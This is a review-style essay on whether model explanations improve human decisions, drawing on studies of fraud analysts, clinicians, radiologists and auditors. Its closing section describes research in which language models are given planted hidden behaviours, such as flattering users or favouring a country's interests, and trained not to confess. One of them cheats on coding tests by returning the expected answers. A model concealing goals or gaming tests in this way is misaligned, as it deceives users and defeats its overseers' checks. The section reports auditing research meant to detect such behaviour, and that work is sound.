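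| Task | Explanation | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlights | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| | Random highlights | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Explain-Top-1 | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| | Explain-Top-2 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| | Adaptive | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| | Expert | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Beer reviews | Explain-Top-1 | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| | Explain-Top-2 | −2 | −3 to −1 |
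| | Adaptive | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| | Expert | 0 | −1 to 1 |

The baseline in the hotel experiment was a prediction alone, while the baseline in the beer and book experiment also included the model's confidence. The gain on hotel reviews might have been smaller against a stronger baseline, since a one-sentence statement about accuracy helped at least as much as any explanation.

Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the disappointing results for beer and books. Almost none of the highlights there contained information about the right answer that wasn't already in people's decisions. But they also maintain that an explanation with little information of its own can help people extract more from the text, so predicting a failure would require knowing that the highlights wouldn't do this either. They also made their argument after seeing the results. A better test would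 be to calculate the values for several new tasks and then see which explanations help. So far, the method has shown how much room for improvement there was, but the random highlights show that people's decisions can improve somewhat without people understanding anything better.

### Does an explanation have to let the user check the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the beer and book experiment, later argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the model's answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI only says that there is a way through, the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If it draws the path, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall.

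In many mathematical problems, finding a solution is slow but checking one is quick. Being able to check makes even a poor model useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who can sort images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy and a model that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the model is right, and otherwise works alone, their accuracy rises to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

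Most highlights don't let a user verify the model's answer. Highlighted praise in a film review, for example, can't establish that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. An exception is a question like where Einstein was born, which a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can settle. Looking for bad reasons isn't enough either, since a model can give a wrong answer for a plausible reason. It can also give the right answer for a bad reason, so a user who notices a bad reason still has to work out the answer from scratch.

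Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the others, people working with the AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three, including the beer and book reviews, they did, but they also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, though Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Their theory also covers only decisions made with an AI's advice, and they accept that explanations that don't allow verification may help people debug a model.

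More direct evidence comes from five maze experiments with 731 participants and a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Explanations reduced overreliance on the harder mazes but not the easy ones, because checking an explanation took much less effort than solving a harder maze. Overreliance also fell when the researchers made the explanations easier to check or paid more for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people follow a wrong answer partly because checking isn't worth the effort, and that designers can change this.

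Guo and colleagues reject verifiability as a general requirement for explanations. They argue that it matches usefulness only when an explanation directly reveals the state, and that an explanation can also help people make better use of what they know. Suppose a model that reads X-rays highlights the lung in 80% of cases and is right in 90% of those. In the other 20%, its highlights fall outside the lung and it is right only half the time. A doctor working alone is right 75% of the time in both situations. Always following the model gives 82% accuracy. If the doctor follows it only when the highlights are on the lung and otherwise uses their own judgment, accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 87%, even though the doctor never verifies an answer.

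These numbers are invented, but they show that verification isn't strictly necessary. Fok and Weld allow for something like this when they say that an explanation may expose a fatal flaw in the model's reasoning, though they think it is rare. Whether they are right depends on how often strange-looking highlights accompany wrong answers. Clark and colleagues' saliency maps would have been a poor warning because they marked watermarks whether or not a network had learned to use them.

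Guo and colleagues' objection also doesn't fit the maze very well. The user can't be certain of anything from a drawn path alone, because the AI may have drawn it through a wall. The path helps because the user can check it against the maze, which already contains the answer. In the terms of Guo and colleagues' theory, verification is one way an explanation can unlock information in the input. It is a particularly safe way for designers, because it still works when the model is often wrong.

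### Choosing an explanation for the listener's decision

Philosophers have used the same mathematics to ask what makes an explanation good in general. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) treats an explanation as a message from a speaker to a listener who has a decision to make. Its goodness is the listener's expected payoff after hearing it minus the expected payoff without it.

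In one example, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought, and Bob, who lives nearby under thatch, asks why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch alone causes such fires, drought alone does, either is enough, or both are necessary. In fact both are necessary. Replacing his roof has a value of 0, while keeping it has a value of 1 if drought alone causes such fires and −1 otherwise. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are both true, and they are equally informative about the causes of fires because each rules out one of the four possibilities. But only the answer about thatch rules out drought alone, the one case in which keeping the roof would be a good idea.

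In this example, an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from either answer. Keeping the roof has an expected payoff of −0.5 before Bob hears anything, so he should replace it anyway. The difference between the answers matters if Bob sometimes makes the worse choice, especially when the options seem close. Harding and colleagues use a standard formula for such mistakes. With its error setting at 1, and if Bob takes the answers literally, he has a 38% chance of keeping the roof without an explanation, 27% after hearing about the thatch, and 42% after hearing about the drought, even though the drought answer is true.

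This account also offers a reply to Kitcher and Salmon's objection about relevance. Harding and colleagues require an explanation to state a real cause, which rules out the astrologer's appeal to the planets. The listener's decision then determines which cause is worth mentioning. Hanson's four explanations of a road death describe parts of the same chain of causes, each for an audience with a different decision to make.

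Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide. Harding and colleagues suggest weighting the possible decisions by how likely they are. If Bob might instead be thinking of moving to a wetter area, the drought becomes worth mentioning. If the speaker can't even list the possible decisions, they can try to tell the listener which factors would change the outcome if altered. A lender writing to refused applicants could use the weighting approach, since it knows that some will want to correct a mistake and others to reapply, but not which ones.

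## Do model explanations help professionals in their work?

Most of the participants so far were students or online workers doing simplified tasks. Someone who reviews payments or reads X-rays for a living may get more out of an explanation, or may already know everything in it. Three studies of fraud detection tested this, each changing the design of the one before. Researchers at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, worked on all three.

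### Three analysts and too much fraud

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional analysts who already used the review system under test. For an online retailer, the system approves payments with low risk scores and declines those with high ones. The analysts decide the uncertain cases in between.

The analysts first worked from the transaction data alone. Next they also saw the score, and finally an explanation of it from one of three attribution methods (SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter). Each explanation listed the six most important features in plain language, with those that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green.

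| What the analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 |

The score saved the analysts time but reduced their accuracy to no better than chance. Adding explanations recovered at least half of the lost accuracy, but with all three explanation methods, accuracy stayed below what the analysts had achieved from the data alone. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain from explanations was not statistically significant, although a later paper described it as significant.

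The researchers chose the transactions so that half were fraudulent, far more than analysts normally see. The analysts approved most payments and caught only 25% to 36% of the fraud, so they seem to have expected the usual amount. A tool that made them slightly more or less willing to approve payments would have changed their accuracy in the study in a way it might not at work.

### Counting the losses in dollars

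*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. The same three analysts reviewed transactions they had not seen before, 500 for each type of display. Only 15% were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue. The analysts could also pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague, as they do at work.

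Accuracy is a poor measure of this job. With 15% fraud, someone who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did with any display. The retailer cares more about money, and the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated what each decision was worth as a multiple of the order's value $v$:

- An approved honest order is worth $4v$, made up of the sale itself and future purchases worth three times as much.
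- A blocked honest order costs $0.8v$ of that. The customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never coming back, which gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.
- An approved fraudulent order costs $3v$, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud.

Percent dollar regret (PDR) is the share of the possible revenue that mistakes destroy:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{value of blocked honest orders} + 3 \times \text{value of approved fraud}}{4 \times \text{value of all honest orders}}$$

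Suppose 100 orders of $100 each include 15 frauds. The possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. Approving everything costs 15 × $300 = $4,500, a PDR of 13.2%. An analyst who catches seven frauds but blocks ten honest orders loses $2,400 to the eight missed frauds and $800 to the blocked orders. The total is $3,200, a PDR of 9.4%. The analyst is right about 82 orders, three fewer than if the retailer approved everything, but saves the retailer $1,300.

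The experiment also had two placebos. In one, the "explanation" listed features at random. In the other, it listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address. Here are the results:

| What the analysts saw | PDR (lower is better) | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Passed to a senior colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 2.2% |
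| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 1.6% |

This time, the score alone saved 28 seconds per decision, though it didn't significantly reduce losses. About 22 of those seconds came from passing on fewer cases, since the researchers added ten minutes for each case passed on.

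None of the explanations significantly improved PDR or accuracy over the model's score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Practice can't account for the slowdown, because the explanations came after the score-only stage, when practice should have made the analysts faster. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts, so the explanations only gave them more to read.

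The study could still have missed a modest benefit or harm. Each display had only about 75 fraudulent transactions, and a few expensive ones can change the PDR a lot. The researchers also based the costs partly on conversations with the analysts after the experiment. But real explanations did no better than the random placebos, which makes a missed benefit less likely.

The analysts rated their confidence after each decision. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME produced the most confidence and the highest accuracy. It also produced the largest losses, although the difference in losses was not significant. The analysts recognized the placebo explanations as bad. With placebos, they rated the available information much lower than when they had no explanation, yet their decisions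 were about as good.

In interviews afterwards, one analyst said the explanations helped by pointing to parts of the data worth checking. Another ignored them when they didn't make sense, and a third double-checked them, which took time. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data, and a record of how accurate past explanations had been. One suggested putting the important information in one window to avoid scrolling, which doesn't require explaining the model.

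### Eight versions of the Shapley value

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in a feature whose value is treated as unknown. They collected 3,735 reviews from 37 people, including some reviews made without an explanation for comparison. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, maternal health, income and two kinds of credit.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, although many of the others knew machine learning well. The study is therefore better evidence about the explanations than about professionals.

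The table shows odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If people are right 75% of the time without an explanation, a ratio of 1.19 corresponds to 78% and a ratio of 0.76 to 70%. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each explanation with having no explanation, while those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

| How the method fills in an unknown feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
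|---|---|---|---|
| With zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With the feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With any value in a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| From other cases, keeping their values together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From other cases, one feature at a time | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| From cases similar to this one | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From an altered case with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
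| From cases with a chosen range of predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably changed accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The ratio of 1.19, for instance, is consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a substantial gain. The effects on confidence were clearer. If 40% of people would have reported strong confidence without an explanation, a ratio of 1.58 would raise that to about 51%.

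Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call this a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Their results are consistent with that risk, but more confidence doesn't show that people followed the model more often when it was wrong. One would expect analysts who had really become surer to send fewer cases to senior colleagues, but those in the earlier fraud study did not, although their confidence also rose. The harm may come later, for example if a confident analyst argues harder for a bad decision or a manager takes the confidence as proof that the tool works.

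The researchers also checked whether the usual technical measures of a good explanation predict what people think of it. One measure tests faithfulness by deleting the highest-ranked features, and another gives higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features. None of the measures was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and people were less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features. The version in the last row of the table was the most concentrated, and people found it confusing. This part of the analysis didn't test whether the measures predict better decisions, and there was little improvement to predict because no version increased accuracy.

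### What hundreds of experiments add up to

Fraud detection is only one job, and the explanations in all three studies were feature attributions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, covering many fields. An effect size here is the difference between two average results divided by their typical spread. An effect size of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

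Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (an effect size of 0.23). Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to either comparison, and they suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations.

The meta-analysis provides broad but indirect evidence, because the experiments it compared differed in their tasks, participants and models as well as in whether they provided explanations. The fraud studies compared the same analysts with and without explanations. Averaging results across experiments could hide a real benefit in some tasks.

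What did matter was who was better at the task alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI when the AI was better. One of the experiments used the same setup for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, professionals should judge this better than the online workers in many experiments, with or without an explanation.

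The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new papers appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (−0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

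This may not contradict the earlier result, because generative AI usually explains itself in sentences, and the new analysis excludes simple predictive models like those that typically come with SHAP charts. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so it includes the benefit of the AI's answer, and the systems that gave explanations may simply have given better answers. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

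### Heatmaps and a biased model

One argument for explanations in medicine is that they will help doctors notice when a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

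Each participant saw two cases without AI. They then saw three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
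| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The harm from the biased model was almost four times as large as the benefit from the ordinary model. Heatmaps clearly did not eliminate this harm. They reduced it by 2.3 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat or made things slightly worse.

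*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study (Malcom and Smith), describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps contained a warning, because they highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. To use this warning, a doctor had to notice that the highlights were on bone, work out that the model was responding to age, and conclude that its prediction was worthless for that patient. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

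The students in the husky experiment made a similar inference about snow, but their task was to judge the classifier. The clinicians had to look for the model's fault while also trying to diagnose a patient.

Other medical studies have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies of whether explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. This count doesn't account for the size or quality of the studies.

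Some of the clearest null results involve saliency maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but the second increase was not significant. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* examines the diagnosis of genetic syndromes from faces. There, saliency maps helped no more than the AI's answer alone, and users didn't find them very useful.

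### Radiologists and written reasoning

The strongest recent result in favor of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, which came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz and included at least one scan. They typed their answers instead of picking from a list. Three groups had help from GPT-4, by then an old model, which had written its advice in a different format for each group:

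| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points |

Accuracy was 7.2 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the diagnosis alone, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. But asking GPT-4 to reason also changed its answers, and it got one more of the 20 cases right. That alone could raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points if everyone followed its answers.

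Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. The advantage of the reasoning remained in a statistical model that controlled for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all formats or wrong in all of them. That comparison is fairer, but it has fewer cases and so is less able to detect a real effect.

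The data on wrong advice don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the bare format. These figures come from a handful of cases that weren't identical in the two groups. They fit better with the reasoning having made correct advice more convincing, which still helps patients if the advice is usually correct.

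The list of five diagnoses did worst, even though it resembles how doctors are trained to think. Radiologists followed its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. Professionals may trust advice more than its content warrants when its format resembles good professional practice.

### Skin experts and blackjack players

The evidence from dermatology is more favorable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested explanations that refer to the visible features dermatologists use to recognize melanoma. The 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when explanations were added (p = 0.013). The score is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on harmless spots. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

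In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied concept bottleneck models, which have such features built in. These models first predict whether a picture shows certain human-defined concepts, such as "plaque" or "scale" on the skin, and then use only those predictions to reach a diagnosis. Users can see the concepts, change any that look wrong, and see how this affects the diagnosis.

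Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures. All saw the concepts and could change them, and half also saw saliency maps. The six with maps got 49 of 60 diagnoses right (81.7%), and the six without got 45 of 60 (75.0%). The p-value was 0.09 in a one-tailed test, which checks only for an improvement, so the result is a reason to run a larger trial. This study can't show whether the concepts helped, because there was no group without them.

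Only 14 of the experts' 93 corrections to the concepts changed the model's diagnosis. The model evidently weighted the concepts differently than the experts expected, so users could understand every concept without understanding the diagnosis.

In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from an AI. Some groups saw only the recommended move. Others also saw the concepts the AI had identified on the table, such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. With the more accurate of two models, players chose the best move 84.6% of the time without these concepts and 91.0% with them. With the less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Furby and colleagues report a significant benefit overall (p = 0.042, again one-tailed), though this was one of several comparisons.

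A blackjack player can check these explanations at a glance. If the AI reports a total of 15 and the cards add up to 18, its advice is probably wrong. Fok and Weld consider this kind of check essential, but a heatmap on an X-ray rarely allows it.

### Research evidence instead of an explanation

Doctors may also prefer to check a recommendation against medical research. For this reason, an IBM designer interviewed by Liao and colleagues built a tool that found relevant papers for each patient, but the interviews didn't measure whether it improved treatment.

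Physicians can show automation bias even when they have evidence besides the AI's advice. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) studied physicians choosing treatments with two competing sources, an AI and an established form of evidence. The study gradually revealed more information about the model and measured whether this changed the physicians' decisions and confidence. It found signs of automation bias, and also signs that some physicians distrusted the algorithm. To find out whether research evidence is better than a model explanation, a trial would have to give each to a different group, with the same AI recommendation, and compare the quality of the decisions.

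### Where explanations helped

Some of the positive results are less informative than they look because of how the studies were designed. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether lung cancer patients would respond to treatment. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they saw a model's prediction together with SHAP values. No group saw the prediction alone, so the SHAP values may have added nothing. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), explanations improved accuracy, but all of the advice was correct, so anything that made people follow it more often would have improved accuracy.

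An explanation that only persuades users to follow the model can also appear to help them in better-controlled studies if the model is much more accurate than they are, as it was with the fake hotel reviews. A trial should therefore include enough wrong advice to measure how the explanation affects users' decisions when the model is wrong.

Among the studies that compared an explanation with the AI's answer alone, those with more promising results used explanations whose content the user could recognize and check. Dermatologists know the signs of melanoma, radiologists can follow a chain of medical reasoning, and blackjack players can count their cards. By contrast, saliency maps for neurosurgeons and attribution charts for fraud analysts left the user to work out what the model had found and whether it was a good reason for its answer.

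This pattern comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, and the favorable results are modest. The analysts' charts are a partial exception, since they showed ordinary features of a payment that an analyst could look up. But an analyst who confirmed that a card was new, for example, would learn only that the model had the right data. That data was already on the analyst's screen, and the analyst still had to decide whether a new card was a reason to suspect fraud.

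## When is an explanation of the model the help a user needs?

A user needs an explanation of the model when their task is to learn about the model itself. This can be true of developers, engineers looking for a bug, auditors checking a system for behavior its makers did not intend, and scientists who want to know what a model has found in their data. More facts about the cases the model assesses, such as payments or patients, would not replace that explanation. A developer who learns that a fraud model relied on a card being new may be nearly done, while a fraud analyst who learns this still has to judge the payment.

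Developers do have uses for such facts. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in fields such as health care, then surveyed 31 model developers. They studied training data attribution, which explains a prediction by identifying the training examples behind it. They found that the key group was developers, who wanted it for debugging, rather than people who only use models. Developers generally preferred information about groups of examples, but most research has tried to estimate how the model's error on a test case would change after retraining without one particular example. In a modern network, that effect can be too small to distinguish from chance.

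*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) describes how a developer might use an attribution. The model reads hospital notes and predicts whether a patient will go home the next day. The developers train a trial version, use SHAP to find words that contribute unusually strongly to positive predictions, hide those words and train the model again. For example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses the word "tomorrow". A model that depends on that word may be repeating the staff's plan instead of predicting anything. SHAP can reveal the dependence, but someone who knows hospitals has to decide that the word is a bad clue.

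### Can people learn to predict a model?

One way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict its answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), collected data from 1,150 online workers, 723 of whom passed the study's checks. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with a classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants also saw attribution maps with the first five images, but nobody saw maps while predicting, so the maps could not give away the answers.

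The participants worked on one of three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves:** the classifier relied on the background, and participants had to discover this bias.
- **Leaves:** the classifier told apart two plant families that lay people can't distinguish by shape, and participants had to learn its strategy.
- **Foxes:** the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would fail.

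The table shows how often they predicted the classifier's answer correctly, averaged over the three tests:

| Map shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Eye-catching regions, unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
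| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped people find the background bias. Saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients significantly helped with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes. These gains are more convincing than those in the hotel-review experiment, where even random highlights raised accuracy by making people agree with a good model. Here people had to predict the model's answer, right or wrong, so trusting the model more gave them no advantage. The unrelated map also did not help.

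No method was best on every task. Grad-CAM scored highest for huskies and lowest for foxes. Faithfulness scores would not have helped a developer choose well either. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion test, and across methods and tasks the scores had little relation to how much a map helped people. If anything, the relation was slightly negative. An explanation can be faithful without being useful, as a complete list of a network's parameters would be for nearly everyone.

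The researchers suspect that the fox maps had the "where but not what" problem that Fel's thesis later raised. A highlight on the ears does not show whether the classifier responded to their width or their pointed tips. Across tasks, the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation, but with only three tasks, some other difference between them could be responsible.

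*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested people with machine-learning experience, who are closer to developers than online workers are. Participants judged which of two networks was more likely to classify an image correctly. Both networks were supposed to detect buses and trains, but one had learned from mislabeled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. People chose correctly 67.8% of the time without saliency maps and 75.6% of the time with artificial "oracle" maps designed to reveal the answer. The difference was not significant, but the study was small and could have missed a real benefit. People with the oracle maps mentioned the problem with cars more often (41.7% against 16.7%), so some may have understood the fault without being able to apply it to individual images.

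### Cues that nobody suspects

When a map highlights snow, users can easily recognize it as a bad clue for a wolf. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when users don't know what to look for. In its hypothetical example, an engineer receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

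The researchers trained networks to rely on a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for each of the cues.

Attribution maps of the faulty networks highlighted the tag and the stripes when these were in the picture. But maps of sound networks also tended to highlight them, much as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks. The maps did not reliably reveal dependence on the blur, which has no clear place or outline to highlight. An engineer who inspected only images without the cue would have had no clear warning.

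In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. The researchers told one group about possible irrelevant cues and left the other to find them. These are the median ratings of the faulty classifier:

| Explanation | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
|---|---|---|
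| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the flawed classifier. The explanations may have raised some doubt in the others, whose median rating was 3 instead of 4. But people who saw influential training images without a warning also gave the sound classifier a 3, so at least some of that doubt was not specific to the flawed one.

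Concept scores, produced by a method called TCAV, measure how strongly a classifier's answer depends on a concept the user has defined, such as stripes. Someone therefore has to think of the cue before the method can find it. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise using attributions to confirm a specific suspicion, with images that contain the suspected cue. But a user who already suspects a cue has a simpler test: add or remove the cue and see whether the answer changes. The researchers used this test to decide which of their networks were faulty.

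A counter-paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes another way to score explanation methods on cues that are unknown in advance, and argues that some of these methods may be effective. A good score would show that an explanation contains a sign of the fault, but not that an engineer would notice it. In the 2022 user study, people who had not been warned mostly didn't act on the sign.

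### Looking for hidden behavior in language models

The experiments so far used image classifiers, but much current work concerns language models and auditors who look for hidden or unintended behavior in them. "White-box" tools read or alter the numbers inside the model, while "black-box" tools need only its responses to prompts. Researchers can test both kinds of tool by planting a behavior in a model and asking someone else to find it.

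Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an auditing game in 2025 with four teams of people. Three of the teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. *AuditBench* therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor.

The benchmark has 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned their behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all had further training not to confess. The agent, a small Anthropic model, questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its behavior. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right, and repeated the audit 16 times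 for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. The best tools were black-box tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. One had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. Another had the audited model write the user's next message, which raised it to 53.2%.

White-box tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On versions with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse.

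Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into features with readable labels, gave little benefit overall but helped a lot in one case. They turned up features about AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent found one model version's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. With helper-written prompts, the agent found it in 15 of 16.

Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces good evidence but the agent fails to use it. In one case, the model being investigated cheated on programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

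Guo and colleagues measured a similar gap with their framework for valuing explanations. They trained two models, one on toxic comments, and asked an auditor to judge whether the model under review had been trained on them. The auditor saw between one and five of the most important autoencoder features. An ideal reasoner would get nearly all the available value from three features. The auditor's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and it rose by 0.02 with three and 0.04 with five, far less than was possible.

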